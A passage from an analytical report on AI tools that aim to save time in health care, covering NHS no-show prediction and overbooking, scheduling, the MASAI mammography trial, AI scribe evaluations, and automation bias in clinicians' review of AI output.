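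Sheffield Children's hospital used its predictions more generously, to help families attend. It had found that parents missed appointments mainly because they got no reminder or had no money for travel. NHS England reports that the hospital texted an extra reminder and an offer of support to families whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 50%. Over a year it recorded just under 6,500 missed appointments, about 24% fewer than the 8,581 it had expected. The expected number came from a benchmark no-show rate of 19.27%, not a control group. That rate is surprisingly low for patients who were predicted to have at least an even chance of missing their appointments. Either the scores overstated the risk, or the benchmark described a different group and the comparison isn't reliable.

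The hospital offered to pay for transport for families with a predicted risk of at least 85% of missing their appointment. In 13 weeks it worked with more than 300 families, arranged taxis, bus tickets or parking for 152, and moved 129 appointments to better times. It estimated that this produced five extra attendances a week, or about 65 in all, which is roughly one for every five families. This help takes much more effort than double-booking, but the extra patients who got care were the ones most likely to have missed it.

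A hospital can sometimes reduce missed appointments without predicting which patients will miss them. University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire used AI to study its booking process and found that messages 14 days and 4 days before an appointment worked best, because patients could cancel in time for someone else to take the slot. No-shows in the group it studied fell from 10% to 4%, according to NHS England.

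*What are we missing?* (2026), which draws on 253 documents and 61 interviews, argues that the NHS has misunderstood the whole problem of missed appointments. It says that policy treats them as waste caused by irresponsible patients, and that AI makes this approach more efficient without changing it. Its criticism of reminders is harsh, given that they do help people who have forgotten. But some of what Laverty and colleagues saw supports its argument. Patients told staff that they had already tried to cancel by phone or email and that nobody had acted on the message. The hospital would have recorded these people as no-shows.

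### The figures from Essex

The best-known NHS tool, made by Deep Medical, predicts no-shows, offers evening and weekend slots to people who can't easily take time off, and makes "back-up bookings" in case patients don't come. Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust tested it in urology, dermatology and pain management from March to September 2023 and extended it to the whole trust in July 2024, according to Digital Health's *Mid and South Essex deploys AI communications solution* (2024).

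The published claims vary a good deal.

- Before the results came in, NHS England's *NHS pilots artificial intelligence software to cut missed hospital appointments* (2023) predicted that the trust could see an extra 80,000 to 100,000 patients a year at full scale.
- After the pilot, NHS England reported a 30% fall in no-shows, with 377 prevented and 1,910 additional patients seen. It estimated that the trust could save £27.5 million a year.
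- The NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Deep Medical*, a promotional page, says that the tool halved no-shows and promises 142,000 extra appointments a year and a 30-fold return on investment.

At the pilot's rate, the trust would see about 3,800 extra patients a year. Other specialties would add to that, but the total would have to grow more than twentyfold to reach even the lower forecast. The savings estimate of £27.5 million a year looks even stranger. NHS England's national figures imply an average cost of £150 per missed appointment, which would make the savings equivalent to about 183,000 appointments a year. NHS England's announcement doesn't explain the calculation or mention a comparison group for the 30%.

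The software also appears to have relied heavily on overbooking in the pilot. Preventing 377 no-shows can account for at most 377 of the 1,910 extra patients. The other 1,533 or more were probably back-up bookings or patients given cancelled slots. Those patients benefited from being seen sooner. NHS England gave no figures on how long people waited when both patients in a double-booked slot turned up, or on whether some groups waited longer than others.

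### Operating theatres

Software for operating theatres usually predicts how long each operation will take. Managers use these predictions to try to fill the theatre's schedule without running over. If they allow too little time, staff work late or cancel the last operation, and if they allow too much, an expensive theatre stands empty.

The best allowance, like a triage threshold, depends on how bad an overrun is relative to idle theatre time. If a minute of overrun is three times as bad as a minute of idle time, the manager should allow enough time for 75% of such operations to finish, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the manager treats the two as equally bad, the figure drops to 50%, and half of the operations will run over. A target for theatre use that ignores cancellations lowers the allowance in the same way.

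Better predictions can help both patients and managers. Suppose that a theatre is open for 480 minutes and has four operations booked, with an expected total of 440 minutes. If the actual total varies around that by a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the list will overrun about 25% of the time. A better model that reduces the standard deviation to 40 minutes lowers the risk to about 16%. But a manager could instead add another 13 minutes of surgery to the list, which would bring the risk back to 25%. The hospital would then get more surgery from the same theatre, and patients would be no less likely to have an operation cancelled. (These figures are invented and assume that the variation follows a normal distribution.)

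The order of the operating list matters too, because the last patient is the most likely to have their operation cancelled. For someone who has fasted and arranged time off, a cancellation is worse than a seven-minute wait, and a delay to cancer surgery could be dangerous.

### Beds and discharge

Bed scheduling software predicts how many patients will arrive and when current patients will be ready to leave. The prediction of A&E admissions described earlier is one example. Staff can use a predicted discharge date to order medicines, book transport or arrange home care, which could help the thousands of patients who are still in hospital but well enough to leave. But staff can also come to treat the date as a deadline, and a patient who leaves too early may come back or die.

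NHS England's business case typically values shorter stays by the bed days they release. If a discharge tool cuts the average stay of 1,000 patients by half a day, it releases 500 bed days. But if the readmission rate also rises from 10% to 12%, and each readmission lasts eight days, the 20 extra readmissions use 160 bed days. A hospital that counted only the original stays would report a saving of 500 bed days instead of 340.

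Even the corrected figure is a poor measure of safety. The hospital would still save bed days until readmissions had risen by more than six percentage points, and by then over 60 more patients would have become ill enough to return. Patients who die at home are not counted as readmissions, so the hospital has to track deaths as well.

The evaluations of no-show tools described above did not measure length of stay, cancelled operations, readmissions or deaths after discharge, so they provide no evidence that theatre, bed and discharge software is effective or safe. A buyer would need those results for the particular product, as well as data on staff overtime and missed breaks, because a fuller schedule can save money by exhausting staff.

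Running a hospital closer to full may also affect some patients more than others. *Rationing by Race* (Singh and Venkataramani, 2022) examined 107,000 admissions to a large American health system. As its hospitals approached capacity, deaths in hospital rose among Black patients but not among White patients. The study isn't about AI, but it is a good reason to check outcomes for different groups of patients, as well as the average, when software helps a hospital fill its last few beds.

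### Whether scheduling is low risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate automated patient scheduling as "Low to Medium" risk. The rating combines medium influence on decisions with low consequences from mistakes, since an error may cause delay, a missed appointment or annoyance but is unlikely to harm anyone's health directly. They conclude that the software can run mostly by itself while people monitor it and step in if something unusual happens. The rating matters in practice because members of the public in the Health Foundation's workshops accepted lighter rules for administrative tools, and American law exempts some administrative software from regulation as a medical device.

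The rating seems right for reminders. An unnecessary text does little harm, and the DrDoctor evaluators looked for harm to patients and found none. Strict approval rules would mainly delay a cheap service that helps some people.

Overbooking is harder to classify. Most of the waits it causes are short, and filling empty slots helps people on the waiting list. But Kandikatla and Radeljić also tell assessors to consider whether anyone would detect an error before it did harm, and unequal waiting is very hard to detect in a single day's schedule. A clerk who saw two patients in one slot would have no reason to step in, because the software is supposed to double-book. Requiring a person to approve every schedule wouldn't help much, because the pattern appears only when someone compares average waits between groups over many clinics.

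The claim that a missed appointment has minor consequences is also doubtful for some patients. Laverty and colleagues cite research showing that people who miss several appointments are more likely to be poor and chronically ill, and have higher death rates. Illness and poverty may cause both the missed appointments and the deaths, so the research doesn't prove that missing care causes the deaths. But it suggests that a patient with a high no-show score may be someone the clinic particularly needs to see.

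"Low to Medium" is too low a rating for tools that set theatre lists and discharge dates. If staff usually follow a predicted discharge date, the tool has a strong influence on a decision that can lead to death. That would be high risk under the framework's own matrix, and the decision would stay with a clinician. Kandikatla and Radeljić say that risk depends on how people use a system, but their single entry for scheduling describes only appointment booking. A hospital that applied this entry to everything its managers call scheduling would give text reminders and early discharges the same level of oversight.

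## Time-saving tools tested for both speed and accuracy

The DrDoctor evaluators had to show both that the software saved money and that patients did no worse. A much larger trial in Swedish breast screening also measured both workload and cancer detection. Radiologists who used AI did little more than half the usual reading and found more cancers. Trials of AI scribes, by contrast, have mostly measured time.

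### One reader or two

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so that the second can catch cancers the first misses. Radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, few of which show cancer, and programmes are short of staff, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study. Recent guidelines that extend screening to more age groups will add to radiologists' workload.

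The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

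The results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
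| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms. Lowering a threshold alone, as in triage, could not have produced this result.

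There are two likely reasons. The software drew radiologists' attention to things they might have overlooked, and it moved second readings away from mammograms that were unlikely to show cancer. The AI group got both changes, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The trial also counted readings, not the time they took, and 44% fewer readings would save less than 44% of the time if each reading took longer.

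### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to show that women are better off. Radiologists might find more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble, while a single reader misses some of the dangerous ones. The researchers therefore made interval cancers the trial's main outcome. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were too small to see at the time, but screening should have caught others.

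The researchers set out to show non-inferiority, meaning a result no more than 20% worse than standard reading. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women under standard reading, a 20% increase would bring the rate to about 2.11, or 35 more cases per 100,000 women.

The observed rate with AI was 12% lower than the standard rate (a ratio of 0.88). But chance can considerably affect the result of a trial this size, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper end was below the non-inferiority limit of 1.20, the researchers could conclude that AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

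Showing non-inferiority takes more than failing to find a significant difference, which any small trial can do. Suppose MASAI had enrolled a quarter as many women and found the same ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval would have run from roughly 0.48 to 1.60. The difference would still not have been significant, but the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority because the researchers could not have ruled out a 60% rise in interval cancers.

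The choice of margin is partly a value judgment. MASAI passed at 20% and would have failed at 15%. Statistics can't determine whether halving the reading would justify 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. It helps that the best estimate was a fall in interval cancers, and that the AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues presented those comparisons as descriptive, so they don't prove that AI made interval cancers less dangerous.

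### Extra cancers and the risk of overdiagnosis

The rates in the table imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may account for part of the gap. The other 65 or so extra cancers presumably would not have appeared during the trial's follow-up. Some would have surfaced at the next screening or later, and finding them early may have spared women harsher treatment or saved their lives. Others might never have caused symptoms. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that can only do harm.

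*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial's findings on early, non-invasive cancers also offer some reassurance. AI-supported screening found 23 more of them, including 12 of the highest grade, but no more of the lowest grade. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the three published analyses of MASAI measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

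The gap also affects the sensitivity figures, because a cancer counts towards sensitivity whether or not it would ever have harmed the woman. If all 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, which is very unlikely, leaving them out would reduce sensitivity in the AI group from 80.5% to about 77%, still above the standard group's 73.8%. The next screening round would help to show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer left to find.

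Despite these doubts, the case for AI-supported reading is strong. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial, and the researchers chose a harm to patients as the main outcome and allowed two years for cases to appear before counting them.

### Images that no specialist reads

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. A health system could save more time by letting software clear the lowest-scoring ones without a radiologist, but the trial doesn't show that this would be safe. In the comparison of Transpara versions, the one used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. A programme that cleared everything below 10 without a human reader would have missed the other 12.9%, about one cancer in eight.

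A newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found, so a programme that cleared every lower score would now miss about one in fifteen of them. A cautious programme would clear only the lowest scores and miss fewer. But the upgrade made almost no difference to interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. The old version gave 45.0% of them a score of 10, and the new version gave 44.5%.

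People with diabetes can develop retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Sánchez describes a trial in which software assessed eye images from 900 people with diabetes, with no specialist checking its results at the time. Its sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% met endpoints set in advance for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. The software therefore had to be proven accurate, unlike the scribes on Ontario's list.

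In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have retinopathy, software this accurate would refer 171 people to a specialist, including 87 with the disease. It would clear the other 829, removing more than four-fifths of the specialists' work but missing 13 people with retinopathy.

Whether 13 missed patients is too many depends on who would otherwise examine these people. In a clinic with no eye specialist, the alternative may be no examination, and the software finds 87 people who might have gone undiagnosed. If specialists already check everyone, a buyer needs to know two things that sensitivity and specificity alone don't show: how many of the 13 the specialists would have caught, and whether those patients will be screened again before they lose any sight.

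### What the scribe studies measured

NHS England's case for scribes relies on Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which studied one scribe, made by Tortus, at nine London sites. One site was the emergency department at St George's Hospital, which announced its results separately in *Emergency department clinicians able to see more patients*.

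Two American studies were randomised. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes or to neither. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin were randomly assigned to start using a scribe in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group.

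| | Time saved | Check on the notes | Outcomes for patients | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Ormond Street Hospital, all sites | Appointments 8% shorter where observers timed them | Clinicians' opinions, plus quality scores at an ambulance call centre | Experience of care, with no significant change | NHS England |
| St George's | 47 minutes a shift | Clinicians' opinions | None | NHS England |
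| UCLA | 9.5% less note-writing time with one scribe, no significant change with the other | Doctors' ratings of how often they saw errors | One mild adverse event | The university's department of medicine and others |
| Wisconsin | About 22 minutes a day | Note quality held up | Not the trial's aim, which was clinicians' well-being | The university's hospital and the US National Institutes of Health |

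Public or university money paid for all of these studies, and the Wisconsin researchers bought their software licences and took nothing from the vendor. So commercial funding doesn't explain why the studies focused on time and well-being.

Great Ormond Street Hospital tried to measure the quality of notes. In an early test with actors as patients, reviewers rated 43% of ordinary notes as good or very good, compared with 100% of those written with the scribe. In real clinics, the improvement disappeared. Reviewers also disagreed widely about the scores, the team worried that reviewers could recognise AI writing, and scoring took a lot of time. The team therefore dropped scoring from the main study and asked clinicians for their views instead.

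Views of the scribes were mostly favourable, but clinicians said the tools in rare cases invented diagnoses and more often failed to record symptoms that patients said they did not have. One clinician feared that busy colleagues would "just cut and paste it over". The ambulance call centre recorded quality scores of 98.5% for scribe users and 98.2% for other staff.

St George's hospital chose three measures of success: the number of patients each clinician saw, the time taken to write the first note, and the time from taking on a patient to deciding what should happen next. All three improved, but none would show whether a patient had gone home with the wrong diagnosis and come back worse.

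### From 47 minutes to 9,000 patients

Economists at the York Health Economics Consortium, whom Great Ormond Street Hospital had commissioned, calculated the 47 minutes saved per shift by multiplying the roughly six minutes clinicians saved on each note by nearly eight patients a shift. The number of patients per shift, which was counted directly, rose from 9.10 to 10.36, a real sign that the time went to patients. But the 24 clinicians had volunteered, and the study compared them only with themselves at an earlier date, when the department may have been quieter or busier.

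The economists then applied the results to all 11,055 full-time-equivalent A&E doctors in England. They assumed that doctors could use 80% of the saved time to see more patients, which gives 0.84 extra patients per shift, or 9,259 for the whole workforce. In July, NHS England cited this as more than 9,000 extra consultations a day.

That would require every A&E doctor in England to work every day of the year, but the same calculation is based on 220 working days per doctor. Spread over 365 days, the gain is about 5,600 patients a day. The economists warned that results from one hospital and a few clinicians might not apply elsewhere.

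NHS England's other headline figure, that scribes let clinicians spend "nearly a quarter more of their time with patients", makes the gain for patients sound larger than it was. The share of an appointment that clinicians spent talking to or examining the patient rose from 70% to 86.5%, but appointments also became 8% shorter. In an appointment that used to take 20 minutes, direct care would go from 14 minutes to a little under 16, an increase of about 13%.

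### Smaller savings in the randomised trials

The time savings at UCLA were modest, partly because doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. Doctors reported "occasionally" seeing clinically significant inaccuracies. Both scribes may have reduced burnout, though Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm that. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that researchers still need to measure the scribes' effects on the quality, cost and experience of care.

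Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians in Wisconsin became less exhausted and less detached from their work, and that their billing codes became more accurate. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* reports that the notes were thorough and accurate. This is the best evidence so far that an AI scribe can save time without making notes worse, but it comes from only 66 clinicians in one health system.

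Other comparisons are less favourable to AI scribes. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* describes a study in which notes by 18 clinicians did better than those by 11 AI scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes another study, of 710 emergency visits, in which an AI scribe matched human scribes on notes about adults but did worse on notes about children. An average score for a whole hospital could hide that difference.

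Even the time savings are uncertain. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found a small average reduction in documentation time, but the confidence interval included a substantial increase.

### Patients, appointments or rest

The best evidence on where the saved time goes comes from a non-randomised study that followed five American health systems for more than two years. *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, from Mass General Brigham, reports that clinicians with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw half an extra patient a week. Over five clinic days, they would save 80 minutes. If a visit lasts 20 minutes, about 10 of those 80 minutes, or one-eighth, went to extra visits, whereas the economists' model for A&E assumed 80%.

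The settings explain some of the difference, because an A&E doctor who finishes a note early can see the next patient in the queue, while a clinic doctor has a fixed list. Even in emergency care, saving time doesn't always mean seeing more patients. London ambulance crews with scribes saved almost three minutes per patient taken to hospital, but the number of patients they saw per shift barely changed.

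Some clinicians in the Great Ormond Street study used the time the scribe saved to finish their day earlier or catch up on email. One who used to take three weeks to send clinic letters now sent them within days, which helps patients whose GP is waiting to change a prescription. An emergency clinician who didn't feel that the scribe saved time still said that "the NHS Trust is getting more doctor time out of me". Another clinician worried about having to see patient after patient, because "part of typing it up is processing the information".

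In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days, and they became more willing to fit in an urgent patient. But a hospital making the business case for scribes can't assume its staff will feel the same relief if it fills every saved minute with another patient.

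### A trial of errors in notes

MASAI and the scribe trials at UCLA and Wisconsin were all randomised, but they differ mainly in the primary outcome the researchers chose. The MASAI team picked a harm that faster reading might cause, decided how much of it would be acceptable, and enrolled enough women to test whether the harm exceeded that limit. Missed cancers are also easier to measure than errors in notes, because most of them eventually lead to a diagnosis that researchers can count. Leaving a drug out of a note may cause no harm for years, or may harm a patient without anyone tracing it back to the note.

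*Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examines six published evaluations of AI scribes in everyday use. None compared AI-written notes with human ones in a structured way, or checked whether results differed by patients' language or demographic group. Hospitals may have done such checks privately, but buyers can't rely on unpublished results.

The checks are feasible. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors reviewed 356 of the 7,545 notes from a two-month pilot for omissions, invented content, content that didn't belong and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. Reviewers may never agree on whether a letter is well written, which was the problem at Great Ormond Street, but they should find it easier to agree on whether the drug in a note matches the one on the recording.

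A non-inferiority trial of note errors would need to be much bigger, but not impossibly big. Suppose that 5% of clinicians' own notes contain a serious error, and that a health system would accept at most one percentage point more with a scribe. If scribes are no worse, researchers would need about 7,500 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of showing it, and more if some clinicians make many more errors than others. Checking 15,000 notes against recordings would cost about £350,000, assuming 15 minutes per note and the £93 an hour that the York economists used for an A&E doctor. The same economists valued the documentation time that scribes could save in English A&E departments at £176 million a year.

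Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's chief clinical information officer, has promised that the technology programme will be "measured rigorously" and focus on outcomes, according to Digital Health News' *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. A trial like this would be a good place to start. It should check both the scribe's first draft and the note the clinician signs, because comparing them would show how many of the errors clinicians catch.

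## Human review and automation bias

The usual argument that scribes and most other efficiency tools are safe is that a clinician checks the output. Ministers in Ontario and England have relied on this argument, and clinicians who use the tools tend to agree with it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians considered a scribe safe as long as somebody examined each note before submitting it.

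For human review to work, the clinician needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the tool, the skill to notice an error, and the freedom to overrule the tool. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it misses, can weaken even a conscientious clinician's review. Acting on wrong output is an error of commission, such as signing a note that contains an invented examination. Overlooking something because the tool didn't mention it is an error of omission, such as signing a note that leaves out the patient's chest pain.

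### Review time and missed errors

Suppose an AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes and 50 contain a serious error. If doctors catch 90% of the errors, 5 get through, and if they catch 60%, 20 get through. The figure of 50 is realistic, since *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors in a two-month pilot found serious errors in 5.3% of the drafts they assessed.

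The share of errors that human reviewers catch seems to vary widely. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. But in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients. Part of the difference may arise because older speech recognition often produced words that made no sense in context, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well.

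Careful review also takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. The table compares that with a one-minute review, using invented catch rates and the £60-an-hour doctor and ten-minute note from the earlier business-case example.

| For 1,000 notes | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per note | 1 minute | 4.5 minutes |
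| Share of errors caught | 60% | 90% |
| Serious errors left | 20 | 5 |
| Doctors' time saved | 150 hours | 92 hours |
| Value of time saved | £9,000 | £5,500 |

Careful review reduces the saving by £3,500 and removes another 15 serious errors, at about £233 each. That seems cheap if the error is a wrong drug, but a business case based on hours would count the lost £3,500 and leave out the avoided errors.

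The savings in real trials leave less time for checking than this. Clinicians in the Wisconsin trial saved about 22 minutes a day. If they saw 20 patients a day, one extra minute spent checking each note would take up 20 of those minutes.

AI drafting may save no time on messages to patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts they got, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more text to review for no benefit.

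A hospital can't easily tell from its records how carefully doctors review drafts. In the scribe pilot, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. If nobody had read the unedited notes, about 7 of the 50 errors would have got through regardless of how well doctors checked the rest. But doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they formally assessed, so an unedited note may have needed no changes.

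### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is much older than language models. In *Automation bias*, Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed 74 studies and estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. People seemed to rely on the software more when they had heavy workloads, complex tasks or little time.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in an experiment that Sánchez describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

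Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The product was fictional and had a 30% error rate, so the experiment can't show how often radiologists make mistakes with real software.

Training may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given unaltered recommendations.

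Nobody in that trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice, which is less worrying than being misled by bad advice. Two American experiments on patients with acute respiratory failure measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. In the 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians, who diagnosed correctly 73.0% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. When they also saw images explaining the model's predictions, the fall was 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

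*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the later experiment, in which 259 clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw a wrong AI prediction.

Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations increased doctors' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors. Citations can have the same effect, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their answers.

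Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones. But in 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI's was wrong. Doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

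These figures make it possible to estimate how accurate a tool has to be before this kind of reliance does more good than harm. The doctors started out wrong 29.2% of the time, and adopted the AI's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. They started out right 70.8% of the time, and gave up their answer in 35.4% of the cases where it was wrong. If the tool is right with probability *a*, whatever the doctor thinks, then

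gain = 0.292 × *a* × 0.643

loss = 0.708 × (1 − *a*) × 0.354

and the two are equal when *a* is about 57%. Doctors who relied on a tool in this way would benefit from any tool more accurate than that. The calculation assumes that they would trust a worse tool just as much, which is plausible if nobody has told them how accurate it is.

An accurate tool can do little harm even when its users show a fair amount of automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of software for reading lung tissue samples, in which pathologists could also look at the tissue themselves. The displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, or about one for every ten wrong predictions.

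### Missing what the tool missed

A missing symptom, unlike a false statement, gives the doctor reading a note nothing to question. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, but the evidence is mixed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

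Some omissions don't matter much. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, six of which left something out. When six doctors wrote notes for those patients by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time. Another problem was a draft that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the false description, but the least experienced doctor left it in.

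How well a reviewer can spot a missing fact depends on what else she knows. A doctor who took part in the consultation can compare the note with her memory, though less reliably at the end of a long day. A doctor reading an AI summary of a patient she has never met has to check the full record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. People also defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

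The NHS App's triage tool raises the same problem when it writes a summary for the clinician who sets a patient's priority. If the summary leaves out a warning sign, the clinician will notice only if she also reads the patient's own answers.

Fox and colleagues also ran the test, mentioned earlier, of three scribes on 142 consultations. *One note in three* (2026) reports that 31.3% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none was possible. A doctor who remembers that the consultation was by phone should catch the error, but the next person to read the note may not know that it was.

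The headline rate depends heavily on the standard of review. On a sample of the same notes, it ranged from 28% under the strictest standard to 97% under the most lenient. The researchers work for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, but they published all the verified failures and the instructions used to find them, so others can check their work.

A hospital could ask a second AI to check the first one's notes. Fox and colleagues tested this by removing a known fact from notes, and none of eight standard designs flagged the incomplete notes reliably more often than the complete ones. Asking "is anything missing?" gives the model no specific fact to look for. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better.

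The most sensitive version of this method caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. If 50 notes in 1,000 had an omission, it would flag 18 of them, miss the other 32, and wrongly flag 59 complete notes. It could help a doctor who still reads every note. A doctor who read only the 77 flagged notes would save a great deal of time but miss most of the omissions.

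### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to know enough to disagree with the tool. In Jabbour's 2025 experiment, seeing wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among doctors and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. That comparison was exploratory, but it is relevant to plans to save money by having less experienced staff do a doctor's task with an AI tool.

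Reviewers can also lose skill if software does most of the work. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes this argument about bone marrow samples. AI is attractive for this work because specialists are scarce and short of time, but specialists who examine fewer ordinary samples may lose the fluency they need to recognise the software's mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after.

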